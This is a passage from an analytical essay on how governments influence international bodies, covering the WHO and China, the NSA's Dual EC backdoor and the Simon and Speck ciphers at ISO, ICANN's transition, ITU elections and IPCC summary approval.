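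On the day the study appeared, Tedros said that the team had struggled to get raw data and had not examined the possibility of a laboratory accident extensively enough. In July he proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and a Chinese vice-minister of health rejected the plan as arrogance towards science. Tedros would probably not have reopened the question that China most wanted closed if he had simply been carrying out its wishes. But he had already accepted terms that let China control the data.

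The WHO then appointed 27 experts from different countries to an advisory group and published their report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, in June 2025. WHO (2025) announced that much of the information needed to test every hypothesis was still missing. It had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and information on the work and safety of its laboratories, according to MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025).

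One member of the group resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked the WHO to remove their names. The remaining 23 later explained their findings in a *Nature* article, excerpted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*. They wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin, but that they could not be certain without more data. Tedros said that all hypotheses remained open.

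This answer suited neither government. The White House had declared that April that the virus came from a laboratory, and China had suggested that it might have originated abroad. China's secrecy provides little evidence for choosing between a laboratory accident and a market origin. People who suspect an accident often cite it, but China also had reasons to hide a market origin, because its officials had failed to control the trade in live wild animals.

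### Taiwan

Since 1972 the WHO's members have accepted Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its territory, as China's only representative. Taiwan attended the annual World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, while its government was on good terms with Beijing. It lost its invitation after voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. The WHO's lawyers say that the Director-General can invite Taiwan only if members clearly support this. Beijing therefore influences the decision partly through other governments, although the Director-General also has to judge how much support is enough.

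In March 2020 the Carnegie Endowment (2020) argued that Chinese influence on the WHO was visible only in Taiwan's exclusion. That judgement came before the leaked recordings and the joint study, and it now looks too generous. Later that month a Hong Kong journalist asked Bruce Aylward, a senior WHO adviser, whether the organisation would reconsider Taiwan's membership. He said he could not hear her, and the call ended. When she rang back and asked about Taiwan's response to the virus, he replied that they had already talked about China. Millions of people watched the interview, which showed that a senior official was afraid to discuss a successful response to the virus, though it was not evidence about the WHO's medical advice.

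Taiwan also says that it warned the WHO on 31 December 2019. In an email that day, it asked for information about pneumonia cases in Wuhan and mentioned that patients were in isolation. Taiwanese officials say that any doctor would have taken the isolation as a sign that the disease could spread between people. The WHO replies, correctly, that Taiwan did not state this in the email. The email was a reasonable request for information but a weak warning, so American officials who cite it as proof that the WHO ignored Taiwan are claiming too much.

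### Whether praise bought access

The best defence of the WHO's tone is that it could not compel China to share anything, and that public criticism might have ended the existing cooperation. The Associated Press thought its recordings suggested something similar, that China withheld information from the WHO and the WHO flattered China to get more. If this defence is right, China should have given the WHO better access after the flattery.

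| What the WHO wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| The genome | Available from 11 January 2020, when a scientist in Shanghai released it without official permission |
| Detailed data on patients | At least two weeks late |
| A visit by foreign experts | Nine days in February 2020, with only a few of the team going to Wuhan |
| Raw data on 174 early patients | Refused in 2021 |
| Early sequences, market records and laboratory records | Still missing in June 2025 |

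The February visit is the strongest evidence for the defence. Tedros secured it at his meeting with Xi, and the mission's analysis of about 56,000 cases gave other countries an early indication of who was most likely to die. But by then China had locked down Wuhan and had reason to want foreign experts to endorse its policy, so it might have admitted them anyway.

The defence fails on the origin of the virus. According to ABC News' *Takeaways from AP report on how the search for the coronavirus origins*, China froze serious work on the question in the first weeks of the outbreak. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), drawing on the same investigation, reported that by 6 January officials in Beijing had closed the laboratory of a scientist who sequenced the virus. The obstruction continued for years, and neither praise nor the criticism that Tedros began in 2021 reversed it.

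The SARS epidemic suggests that public criticism can sometimes push a government to disclose more. In April 2003 Gro Harlem Brundtland, who then led the WHO, publicly rebuked China for its secrecy. Within weeks China had dismissed its health minister and begun reporting far more cases. However, a Chinese army doctor had also exposed the cover-up, and China was less powerful then, so Brundtland's success does not prove that Tedros could have done the same.

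The defence also overlooks how such praise makes the WHO's statements less informative. If an organisation calls a government transparent whether or not that government is sharing data, listeners learn nothing from the the statement. Once people notice this, they will also discount sincere praise. The WHO could have thanked China for each thing it actually supplied and said nothing about transparency in general. That would have been polite enough to keep most of the cooperation the WHO received, without requiring anyone to vouch for something false.

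### The American departure

Trump first gave notice of withdrawal in 2020, and Joe Biden cancelled it on taking office. Trump gave notice again on 20 January 2025, and the United States announced its departure on 22 January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) lists the official reasons as the WHO's mishandling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its inability to show independence from the political influence of its members. The health department complained that the WHO's leaders had "echoed and praised China's response", according to WIBC's *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO*. The WHO's tone towards China, which may have helped it in Beijing, therefore seriously damaged its standing in Washington.

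Trump also complained in his order that China contributed nearly 90% less than the United States, as quoted in Colorado Politics' *US officially leaves the World Health Organization* (2026). That is wrong for the 2025 dues, since China owed about a third less. The claim is roughly right only for total contributions, and most of the US total was voluntary.

Some American complaints were that the United States had too little influence over the WHO, rather than that China had too much. A senior health official objected that the United States had provided up to 25% of the WHO's funding but no American had ever led it. According to Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*, a proposal the administration reviewed in 2025 recommended pushing for reforms and American leadership instead of leaving. A government that wanted only an impartial WHO would have had no reason to care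 about its leader's nationality.

With the departure, the WHO lost its largest donor, which had provided about 18% of its funding, and faced a gap of roughly $600 million through the end of 2025, according to Swissinfo. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025, and 林 reports that 2,371 of them have since left.

Whether the United States has legally left the WHO is still in dispute. When it joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if it paid what it owed. It gave notice but did not pay its dues for 2024 and 2025, a debt that CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts at $278 million and other reports at about $260 million. Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law, told Fortune (2026) that leaving also required an act of Congress. The WHO's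 executive board avoided the question in February 2026, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). In May, the United States missed the World Health Assembly for the first time. As EpiNews' *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* describes, members suspended its right to vote at the 2027 assembly over its unpaid dues, which makes sense only if the United States is still a member.

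Argentina followed the United States, but the status of its exit is just as unclear. The WHO's constitution has no provision for leaving, and when the Soviet Union and six allies tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, the organisation treated them as inactive members, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. TAG24's *Argentina takes another big step in WHO withdrawal* reports that in May 2026 members noted Argentina's letter and resolved, in wording copied from 1950, that no further action was desirable for now. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Making Argentina Less Safe* (2026) treats this as acknowledgement of the withdrawal, while Health Policy Watch describes it as a decision not to recognise the withdrawal. The compromise seems deliberately ambiguous. Hungary, Israel and Russia also said in 2025 that they would explore leaving, according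 to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The US departure may increase the Chinese influence that Trump complained about. In Stone's terms, the United States had structural power while it could threaten to leave, and it lost most of that power by leaving. China pays the largest dues of the remaining members, and 林 reports that China is backing a Chinese health official, Song Li, to succeed Tedros. Even if Song were impartial, critics would probably think her election confirmed what they already believed.

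### Who trusts the WHO

Americans disagreed about the WHO along party lines within months of the outbreak. The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,957 American adults in spring 2020 and found that 62% of Democrats thought the WHO had handled the virus well, compared with 28% of Republicans. Trump had suspended US funding for the WHO shortly before, so many respondents may have been following their party more than judging the organisation.

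Trust varied even more between countries. That summer Pew asked 14,276 people in 14 advanced economies a similar question. In the median country 63% approved of the WHO's performance, but only about a quarter did in Japan and a fifth in South Korea. Both are close to China and had early outbreaks, so people there may have paid more attention to the WHO's treatment of China. However, the question was about performance, so someone who thought the WHO was impartial but slow would also have rated it poorly.

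Experiments can separate these possibilities better than polls. Researchers tested whether reading that the WHO was impartial and expert would make 2,865 Americans trust its health information more than the same information from American officials. They report an effect among political independents. People who already follow a party's line on the WHO may be less swayed by this description.

The clearest evidence on whether people follow the WHO's advice comes from a survey of 950 adults in Taiwan in May and June 2021. It found that the WHO's endorsement made a vaccine more acceptable to people who trusted the WHO more than the country that made the vaccine, but less acceptable to those who trusted that country more.

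The Taiwanese experiment compared people who already differed in trust, so it cannot show how much of their distrust came from the belief that China influenced the WHO. To measure that, researchers would have to tell a random half of the respondents about, for example, the terms of the 2021 joint study, and see whether they became less willing to take a vaccine that the WHO recommended.

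## Technical standards for encryption, internet names and telecommunications

Standard-setting bodies publish specifications and do not inspect or accuse anyone. Most companies follow the specifications because their customers and suppliers do. A government can use a standard to favour its own companies or, in encryption, to hide a weakness that only its spies can exploit. The United States almost certainly hid such a weakness in an international standard in the 2000s, and few people outside cryptography worried about it until 2013. China has promoted its technology more openly at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and its most ambitious proposal there met immediate suspicion and failed.

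### How ISO and the IEC make a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, run a joint committee for computing standards. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. Some, such as China's, are government agencies, while the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States, is a private non-profit organisation.

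Experts from these countries argue over the text in working groups, and the national bodies vote on it between meetings. The cryptography group meets every six months, each time in a different country. A proposal goes through four stages:

1. In a study period, the experts ask whether the standard is needed and whether the technology is sound.
2. They revise a working draft under an editor, who answers everyone's comments.
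3. The national bodies vote on a committee draft and must give reasons for voting against it.
4. They vote again on a nearly final text, which ISO and the IEC then publish.

The committee stage requires consensus, which the rules define as the absence of sustained opposition on important points. If consensus is in doubt, the committee's officers may accept a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. Many national bodies have no cryptographers, so they abstain or approve drafts by default, which leaves the decision largely to the countries that have them.

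Employers, rather than ISO, pay the experts' salaries and travel costs. These employers may be companies, universities or government agencies. The rules say that experts in a working group act in a personal capacity, but an expert paid by an intelligence agency is likely to keep the agency's interests in mind. The arrangement also favours employers that can afford to take part for years. A university may struggle to send a professor to two meetings a year for four years, while a large telecoms company or an intelligence agency can easily send several people.

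### The hidden key in Dual_EC_DRBG

A computer needs random numbers to make the secret keys that protect a message. It usually collects a little real randomness and uses a formula to stretch it into a long series of numbers. Some of these numbers travel openly over the network, which is harmless as long as nobody can use them to predict the others.

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is one such formula. It uses a secret number and two constants published in the standard, P and Q. At each step it multiplies the secret number by Q to produce an output and by P to produce the next secret number.

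Suppose P is 15, Q is 5 and the secret number is 7. The output is 7 × 5 = 35, and the next secret number is 7 × 15 = 105. An eavesdropper who sees 35 and knows that P is three times Q can triple the output to get 105, and then predict every later output.

If the constants P and Q in Dual EC were ordinary numbers, such as 15 and 5, anyone could find the factor of three that links them by dividing. They are instead points on an elliptic curve, where multiplication is easy but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Whoever chose the constants could have multiplied Q by a secret factor to get P, and that factor would then work as a hidden key. Such a factor always exists, and other people cannot tell from the constants whether anybody knows it.

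*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes how the researchers and their colleagues tested whether such a key would be useful in practice. They did not have the real key, so they put their own constants into four software libraries that protect web connections. Using a small computing cluster, they broke a connection made by one version of a library from the security company RSA in under three seconds. The slowest attack on Microsoft's library took about three hours.

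### How Dual EC became a standard

In 2003, ISO and the IEC had a well-advanced draft standard for random numbers that did not include the Dual EC generator. Of the 24 countries that voted on the draft, 19 approved it. Only the American national body objected to the whole document, and it attached a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC. Bernstein and colleagues report that the standard published two years later included the generator. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spy agency, had written Dual EC, and in an internal memo it described the effort to get it adopted as "a challenge in finesse".

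The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency whose standards companies follow worldwide, was preparing a similar document. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of its two authors, asked a colleague outside NIST where Q came from. The colleague replied that Q was in essence the public half of a key whose private half was a random number. He said there was another way to generate Q, but the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. An eavesdropper would need the private half, and the other method would have made it much harder for anyone to have that number. Kelsey later said he had not understood why this mattered.

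NIST published its standard, which included the Dual EC random number generator, in June 2006, although a Norwegian cryptographer had warned it in March that the generator's output was measurably not random. The standard explained how users could make their own constants, but a product that used them could not get the certificate that American agencies required. In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers publicly explained how a hidden key could work. NIST kept Dual EC, replying that it had no evidence that anyone had the "secret numbers".

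Cryptographers had worried about a similar trick before 2007. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) notes that when NIST proposed a standard for digital signatures in the early 1990s, cryptographers feared that someone could choose one of the standard's prime numbers to make signatures easy to forge.

### What the disclosures of 2013 changed

In September 2013, newspapers published NSA documents from the former contractor Edward Snowden that described a programme to influence encryption standards. NIST immediately advised against using the Dual EC generator. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in its software. NIST removed the generator from its draft guidance in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm" (NIST 2014). Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015)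 announced the final version of the guidance. Elaine Barker had also co-written the 2006 standard. ISO withdrew its approval of the generator too.

The NSA has never admitted planting a hidden key. Richard George, a former technical director there, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use and had told NIST that other people could choose their own constants. His account is hard to reconcile with the certification rule, or with the payment to RSA, which spread the generator to other people's products. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* quotes the agency's research director, Michael Wertheimer, who called its failure to drop support for Dual EC "regrettable". Critics pointed out that he had not denied there was a hidden key. Nobody has published the key or shown that the agency read a particular message with it, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason to forbid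 discussion of a safer way to choose Q.

For about eight years, a government had steered an international standard while most of its users trusted it. Specialists had considered Dual EC discredited since 2007, yet dozens of commercial software libraries still offered it in 2013. Buyers had seen that these libraries were certified, and few would have read a conference talk by two Microsoft researchers.

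Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer who helped review the affair, thought the flaw in Dual EC might have done little practical harm because few people had used it. But he called the damage the disclosures did to NIST's credibility "considerable" and said that other standards it had developed with the NSA now needed review, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) counted credibility and neutrality among the agency's main assets.

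NIST seems to have been careless rather than complicit. Kelsey had written in a draft that he was at "the limit of my competence" and had asked for help from, among others, "the NSA guys". Help Net Security's *NIST releases report on cryptography expertise* quotes the reviewers as writing that NIST could seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and "reject it when warranted". American law requires NIST to consult the NSA, so stricter independence rules alone would not have helped much. NIST needed its own mathematicians who could tell when the advice was bad.

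### Simon and Speck

In June 2013, the month of Snowden's first disclosures, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two new families of ciphers for devices with very little computing power, such as sensors. The American national body, ANSI, proposed them for an ISO/IEC standard in the autumn of 2014, but later said that it had only forwarded the proposal and did not endorse it. Two of the NSA's designers became the project's editors, so they were in charge of answering objections to their own work.

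Only four national bodies answered the first request for views. The United States and Russia supported the ciphers, while Germany and Norway opposed them. Israel and Japan later joined the opponents. The dispute therefore did not follow the usual political alliances.

The experts mostly wanted to know why the NSA had designed the ciphers as it had. Designers normally publish the attacks they have tried and explain choices such as the number of rounds, which is how many times a cipher scrambles the data. Fewer rounds make a cipher faster but easier to break. The NSA offered no such explanation until 2017, in a paper that relied largely on the published work of outside academics. The NSA claimed that at least 25% of the rounds in every version were beyond what anyone could attack. Experts calculated from the paper's own figures that this margin was no more than about 18% for any version of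 Speck.

At a meeting in Berlin that October, experts asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics found later, and whether it knew of others. The editors refused to answer either question. NSA's later *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* states that the agency knows of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers. This does little to reassure a suspicious reader, since an agency that had planted a weakness would say the same.

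Some delegates said openly that they distrusted the NSA. "I don't trust the designers," Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman told Reuters (*NSA backs down in encryption row*, iTnews). A German delegate asked how anyone could rely on ISO standards if the algorithms came from a source that had compromised them a few years earlier. People at a 2015 meeting in Jaipur recall an NSA expert calling Dual EC the elephant in the room and saying that the agency had apologised and it was time to move on.

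The NSA gave up the smaller versions of the ciphers in 2017, but the votes hardly moved:

| Committee ballot | For | Against | Share of votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% | Short of two-thirds |
| Mid-2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% | Just over two-thirds |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% | Short of two-thirds |

The NSA describes the threshold as "effective 75%", perhaps because the draft would have failed at the next stage if more than a quarter of the votes had been against it. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted for another ballot and four abstained.

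### A technical flaw or the proposer's record

Nobody had broken the full ciphers. The NSA counts more than 70 papers on their security, and a British delegate, Chris Mitchell, supported the ciphers for that reason, although he told Reuters that trust in American government participants was "now non-existent". The working group gave the designers' refusal to supply more information as a reason for its decision, and noted that the dispute was harming ISO's reputation and spreading to other projects. It wrote that the decision was not a judgement on the security or quality of the algorithms.

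The opponents made technical arguments that would have applied no matter who designed the ciphers. The safety margins looked thin, and the number of rounds followed no visible rule. The need for new ciphers was also doubtful, since the standard already contained two for small devices, from the French company Orange and the Japanese company Sony, as Tech Monitor notes. The retired head of the NSA's defensive division told Reuters that there were legitimate questions about whether anyone needed the new ones.

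But how much explanation was enough probably depended on the NSA's record. *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (Ashur and Luykx, 2018) celebrated the result, and its title makes fairly clear that opponents had the Dual EC DRBG case in mind. Russian designers evidently did not face the questioning that the NSA did. In 2018 ISO and the IEC included Streebog, a Russian algorithm for producing digital fingerprints of files, in a standard. The following year the French cryptographer Léo Perrin showed that a table at its core had a hidden structure, although its designers had suggested that they chose the table at random. Nobody has shown that the structure weakens Streebog.

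This was reasonable up to a point. Years of failed attacks make a cipher more credible, but they cannot rule out a weakness that only its designer knows about. Evaluators therefore have to estimate how likely the designer is to have hidden one, and the NSA's past conduct is relevant to that estimate. But it would be a mistake not to ask for an explanation from a designer with no known record of deceit. Requiring every proposer to explain every constant and design choice would have stopped Dual EC and treated the NSA and the Russians alike.

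In November 2018, after the rejection, ISO published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags, the small chips that identify goods in warehouses and shops, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different subcommittee, which deals with barcodes and tags, had prepared them. Its members needed ciphers that would run on chips with hardly any power, and they may have cared less about the NSA's past. ISO had rejected and approved the same ciphers within seven months, so an ISO number on a product is weaker evidence than it seems that cryptographers trust the ciphers inside.

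### The American contract with ICANN

The endings of internet addresses, such as .org and .fr, all appear in a central list called the root zone. Deleting an ending from this list would gradually make every site under that ending unreachable for most users. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, has managed the list since shortly after it was founded in 1998. Until 2016 it did so under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, whose officials had to authorise every change.

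US Commerce Department officials routinely approved changes to the internet's central list of top-level domains. The best-known case of pressure concerned .xxx, a domain for pornographic sites. In 2005 the department asked ICANN to delay it after thousands of Americans complained. ICANN then rejected the domain and did not approve it until 2011. Other governments had also objected, so American pressure may not have been decisive. There is no publicly known case of the United States removing another country from the internet.

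Snowden's documents nevertheless made the contract much harder to defend. They did not show that anyone had misused the root zone, but they described surveillance by the NSA, a different part of the US government, and this reduced trust in the government as a custodian of internet names. In October 2013 the heads of ICANN and other technical organisations called for ICANN to become more international sooner. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, whose communications the NSA had monitored, hosted a conference on the subject the following April.

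In March 2014 the United States announced that it would give up its role overseeing ICANN, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation took its place. Some Republican senators warned that this would help Russia and China to control the internet, and four American states sued to stop it. A judge refused their request, and the US contract with ICANN expired at the end of September 2016. Internet companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments gained a joint power to reject ICANN's budget and remove its directors.

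Alexander (2026) writes in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that the transfer "defanged charges" that the US government controlled the internet. She managed the transfer for that government, so she is not a neutral judge, but a later dispute supports her claim. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to disable Russia's top-level domains. ICANN refused, saying it did not take such unilateral action. If the old contract had still been in force, Ukraine could have taken its request to the US government, and both sides would have treated the answer as an American decision.

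Another dispute shows that some American influence survived. In 2020 a private investment firm wanted to buy the organisation that runs .org. California's attorney general, who supervises non-profit companies in the state, urged ICANN to block the sale, and ICANN did so about two weeks later. Many charities had also opposed the sale, and ICANN might well have blocked it anyway, but no foreign official has the same legal authority over ICANN.

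The transfer did not satisfy governments that want more control themselves. It weakened the objection that ICANN answered to Washington, but officials who think states should govern the internet had as much reason to object after 2016 as before, and perhaps more, since ICANN now answered to no government. DENIC, which runs Germany's .de, expected in its *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) that the ITU's conference later that year might again discuss who should manage critical internet resources. The report also describes how several governments have tried since 2005 to turn the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations discussion meeting, into a place where states negotiate.

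### China's "New IP" proposal

The ITU is a United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and writes voluntary telecoms standards. Its members are 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, but only the states vote for its leaders. Governments that want more state control over the internet have therefore often preferred it to ICANN.

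In September 2019 the Chinese company Huawei, with two Chinese state-owned operators and a government ministry, asked the ITU to begin work on "New IP", a replacement for the protocols that carry internet traffic. They argued that the existing protocols could not guarantee the speed and timing needed for uses such as holograms or remote surgery. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers that maintains those protocols, replied that it saw no need for a replacement and that engineers could extend the existing ones. Western governments and European network operators also objected. Critics feared the new design would make it easier for a state to identify users and cut them off. Huawei said the work was purely technical.

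The ITU did not adopt New IP, though Chinese companies later proposed some related ideas under other names. The proposers had never published a complete design, so critics were partly judging what it might become. Much of their suspicion came from China's censorship at home, just as suspicion of Simon and Speck came from Dual EC. Critics in both disputes complained that the proposers had explained too little, but they found no hidden mechanism for spying or control.

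The proposer's nationality distinguishes these cases less well than whether the proposal changed the standard and whether the proposer concealed its purpose. Both almost certainly happened with Dual EC. New IP changed no standard, and its sponsors openly presented it as a replacement for the internet's basic design. Open proposals of this kind alarm people because they are visible, which also gives people time to stop them.

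### Chinese and American officials at the ITU

Several Chinese citizens have led standards organisations. Zhao Houlin, a former official of China's telecoms ministry, was the ITU's Secretary-General from 2015 to 2022. Zhang Xiaogang was president of ISO from 2015 to 2017, and Shu Yinbiao led the IEC from 2020 to 2022.

Zhao gave critics some grounds for concern. In 2019 he publicly defended Huawei against American accusations that its equipment was a security risk, saying he had seen no evidence. He may have been right about the evidence, but the head of the ITU did not need to take a side. But New IP failed while he was in office. The Secretary-General can promote a subject, but members' representatives and experts write the standards in study groups, and Zhao could not make them accept one.

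Chinese companies have had more success through ordinary committee work. They drafted much of the ITU's early work on facial recognition, which few Western companies had tried to shape there. Such standards are voluntary, but some developing countries base their own rules on them. In 2016 the industry group that sets standards for 5G mobile networks chose Huawei's preferred error-correcting method for control signals and the American company Qualcomm's preferred method for data. Chinese internet users later accused the computer company Lenovo of disloyalty because it had not backed Huawei in an early round of voting. That is good evidence of public pressure on Chinese companies to vote together, but the result was a compromise, and engineers had technical reasons to prefer each method for its purpose.

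Counts of Chinese proposals or committee chairs are weaker evidence of influence. A company can submit a hundred trivial proposals, and the NSA's designers, even as editors of the project, could not get their ciphers Simon and Speck approved. A better test would compare how often each country's proposals are included in the published text, after adjusting for how outside engineers rate their quality.

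In September 2022 the ITU's members elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who had worked at the ITU for decades, to succeed Zhao. She beat Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy minister, by 139 votes to 25. Commentators often described the election as a choice between an open internet and a state-controlled one, and in 2021 Russia and China had jointly called for the ITU to play a larger part in running the internet. But Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months before the vote, so many governments would have rejected a Russian candidate whatever they thought about the internet.

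Bogdan-Martin won a second term on 12 November 2026 at a conference in Doha, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* reports that she had no challenger. The result shows that hardly any government found her unacceptable, but because she ran unopposed, it doesn't show how many consider her impartial. China might have had reasons other than her impartiality for not contesting a post it was likely to lose.

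Members also elected the United States and China to the 48-seat Council, which governs the ITU between conferences. Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026) lists an American and a Chinese member on the 12-seat Radio Regulations Board, which hears disputes over frequencies and satellites. Russia did not win a seat on either body. No African holds any of the five top posts, because Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe as head of the development bureau.

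Alexander welcomes the outcome because it leaves "democratic nations in control of ITU leadership". This is true of four of the five posts, since the new Deputy Secretary-General comes from Bahrain, a monarchy with little democracy. It is also an odd argument for the ITU's neutrality. *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU* (Neenan, 2026) calls Bogdan-Martin the American government's preferred candidate, and anyone who thought Zhao's nationality made the ITU partial to China should also worry that hers makes it partial to the United States.

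At least one decision during Bogdan-Martin's first term went against American interests. Iran complained that Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, was operating on its territory without permission. In 2023 the Radio Regulations Board agreed that this broke the rules, and it later pressed the United States and Norway, which had registered the satellites, to have the terminals in Iran switched off. Bogdan-Martin does not control the Board, just as Zhao did not control the study groups that dropped New IP. The Board applied a rule that Iran and the United States had both accepted, but the ruling helped a government that wanted to censor its citizens. People who judge the ITU by whether it protects an open internet may therefore count the ruling as a failure.

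## Scientific panels on climate and on AI

The members of two United Nations panels, one on climate change and one on AI, read published research and tell governments which conclusions it supports. The panels do not inspect anyone or set standards. Governments approve the summary of every climate report line by line, so they influence its wording openly and under written rules. They appoint the AI panel's members but have no formal say over what those members write. Critics have questioned the independence of both panels. In early 2026, the United States withdrew from the climate panel and voted against the AI panel.

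### How governments approve a climate summary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists write its reports over a cycle of six or seven years, in five stages:

1. Governments agree on an outline of the chapters.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. For the current cycle it picked 664 people from more than 3,700 nominees.
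3. Outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. The authors must answer every comment, and the 2021 volume on physical science drew more than 78,000.
4. Delegates meet the authors for a week or so and go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until no government objects.
5. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them.

The authors attend the fourth stage and can refuse any wording that contradicts their chapters. Delegates can therefore delete or soften a sentence much more easily than insert a false one. This protection is incomplete because the rules also let authors adjust the chapters afterwards to match the approved summary.

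Governments also influence the IPCC by electing its leaders. In 2001, the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether Robert Watson, the atmospheric chemist who chaired the IPCC, could be replaced at American request. In April 2002, the same month it had Bustani dismissed from the OPCW, the United States backed Rajendra Pachauri of India, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49. But this was an ordinary election at the end of a term, and Pachauri proved at least as outspoken about climate change as Watson had been.

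### The figures deleted in Berlin

The best-known deletion from a summary happened in Berlin in April 2014, when delegates were approving the volume on cutting emissions. The draft grouped countries by income and showed that emissions had risen fastest in upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China. Several developing countries objected. Governments were negotiating what became the Paris climate agreement, and a chart in an approved summary could have been used to argue for giving those countries new obligations. The delegates removed the figures and the text about them, but the material stayed in the technical summary and the chapters, which fewer politicians read.

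Some authors protested. David Victor, an American political scientist who had helped lead a chapter, and two colleagues criticised the deletion in *Science*. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had cut about three-quarters of another part of the summary, sometimes because only one or two governments objected, and that the document might as well be called a summary by policymakers.

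Three other authors, including Navroz Dubash of India, had more sympathy for the delegates. They pointed out that the choice of how to group countries has political consequences even when every number is right. Barnett and Finnemore make a similar point about deciding who counts as a refugee. These consequences explain why governments fought over the figures, but they don't justify leaving the summary with no breakdown by income. The delegates could have kept the figures and added a second set that grouped countries differently.

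Defenders of line-by-line approval usually argue that it binds governments to the findings, because a government that has agreed to every sentence cannot dismiss the summary as somebody else's opinion. The record is mixed. In October 2018 governments approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from formally "welcoming" the same report. The American government had already said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

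Government approval may be more useful in court. When the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave its opinion on climate change in 2024, it noted that none of the participants, including China, had challenged the authority of the IPCC's reports. However, states might have deferred to such a thorough review of the science even without government approval.

### How far the summaries depart from the science

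In 2016, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of several IPCC summaries with the approved versions. Government review and approval usually lengthened the summaries, by 17% to 53%, but shortened politically sensitive passages on which delegates could not agree. In the one summary the researchers followed through every draft, most changes came before the delegates met, when the authors were answering written comments.

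So the Berlin deletion was not typical. But the study measured the length and purpose of the changes, and a summary can get longer and still lose its most important sentence. The study also could not detect what authors left out of their drafts because they expected a government to strike it. Authors could do this without being asked, as at the World Bank.

An example with invented numbers shows how deletions affect a reader's confidence. Suppose the authors consider 200 statements, half of them well supported, and their draft includes 90 of the well-supported statements and 10 of the weak ones. Delegates then delete 30 of the well-supported statements because some government dislikes them, along with 5 of the weak ones.

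| | Well supported | Weak | Chance that a statement is well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the authors' draft | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Missing from the draft | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| In the approved summary | 60 | 5 | 92% |
| Missing from the approved summary | 40 | 95 | 30% |

A statement that governments have approved is as credible as it was before, or slightly more so. The IPCC's 2021 summary called it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the climate, and this is more persuasive because Saudi Arabia and Russia agreed to the word. Readers can infer much less from an omission. The absence of a chart on emissions by income, for example, is almost no evidence of whether the data were good.

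### The American withdrawal from the IPCC

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. The IPCC has no treaty to renounce, so withdrawal means American officials no longer attend its meetings, nominate authors or pay contributions. Much of this had already begun. In February 2025 the government kept its delegates away from a planning meeting in China and cancelled the contract for staff who supported an American co-chair.

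American scientists can still write for the IPCC, because observer organisations can nominate them. A group of American universities formed an alliance to do this in 2025. The IPCC therefore loses money and staff more than expertise from the withdrawal. The United States also lost its power to block a sentence, which was American officials' most direct way to correct the IPCC if they believed it exaggerated climate change.

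### The rules of the UN's AI panel

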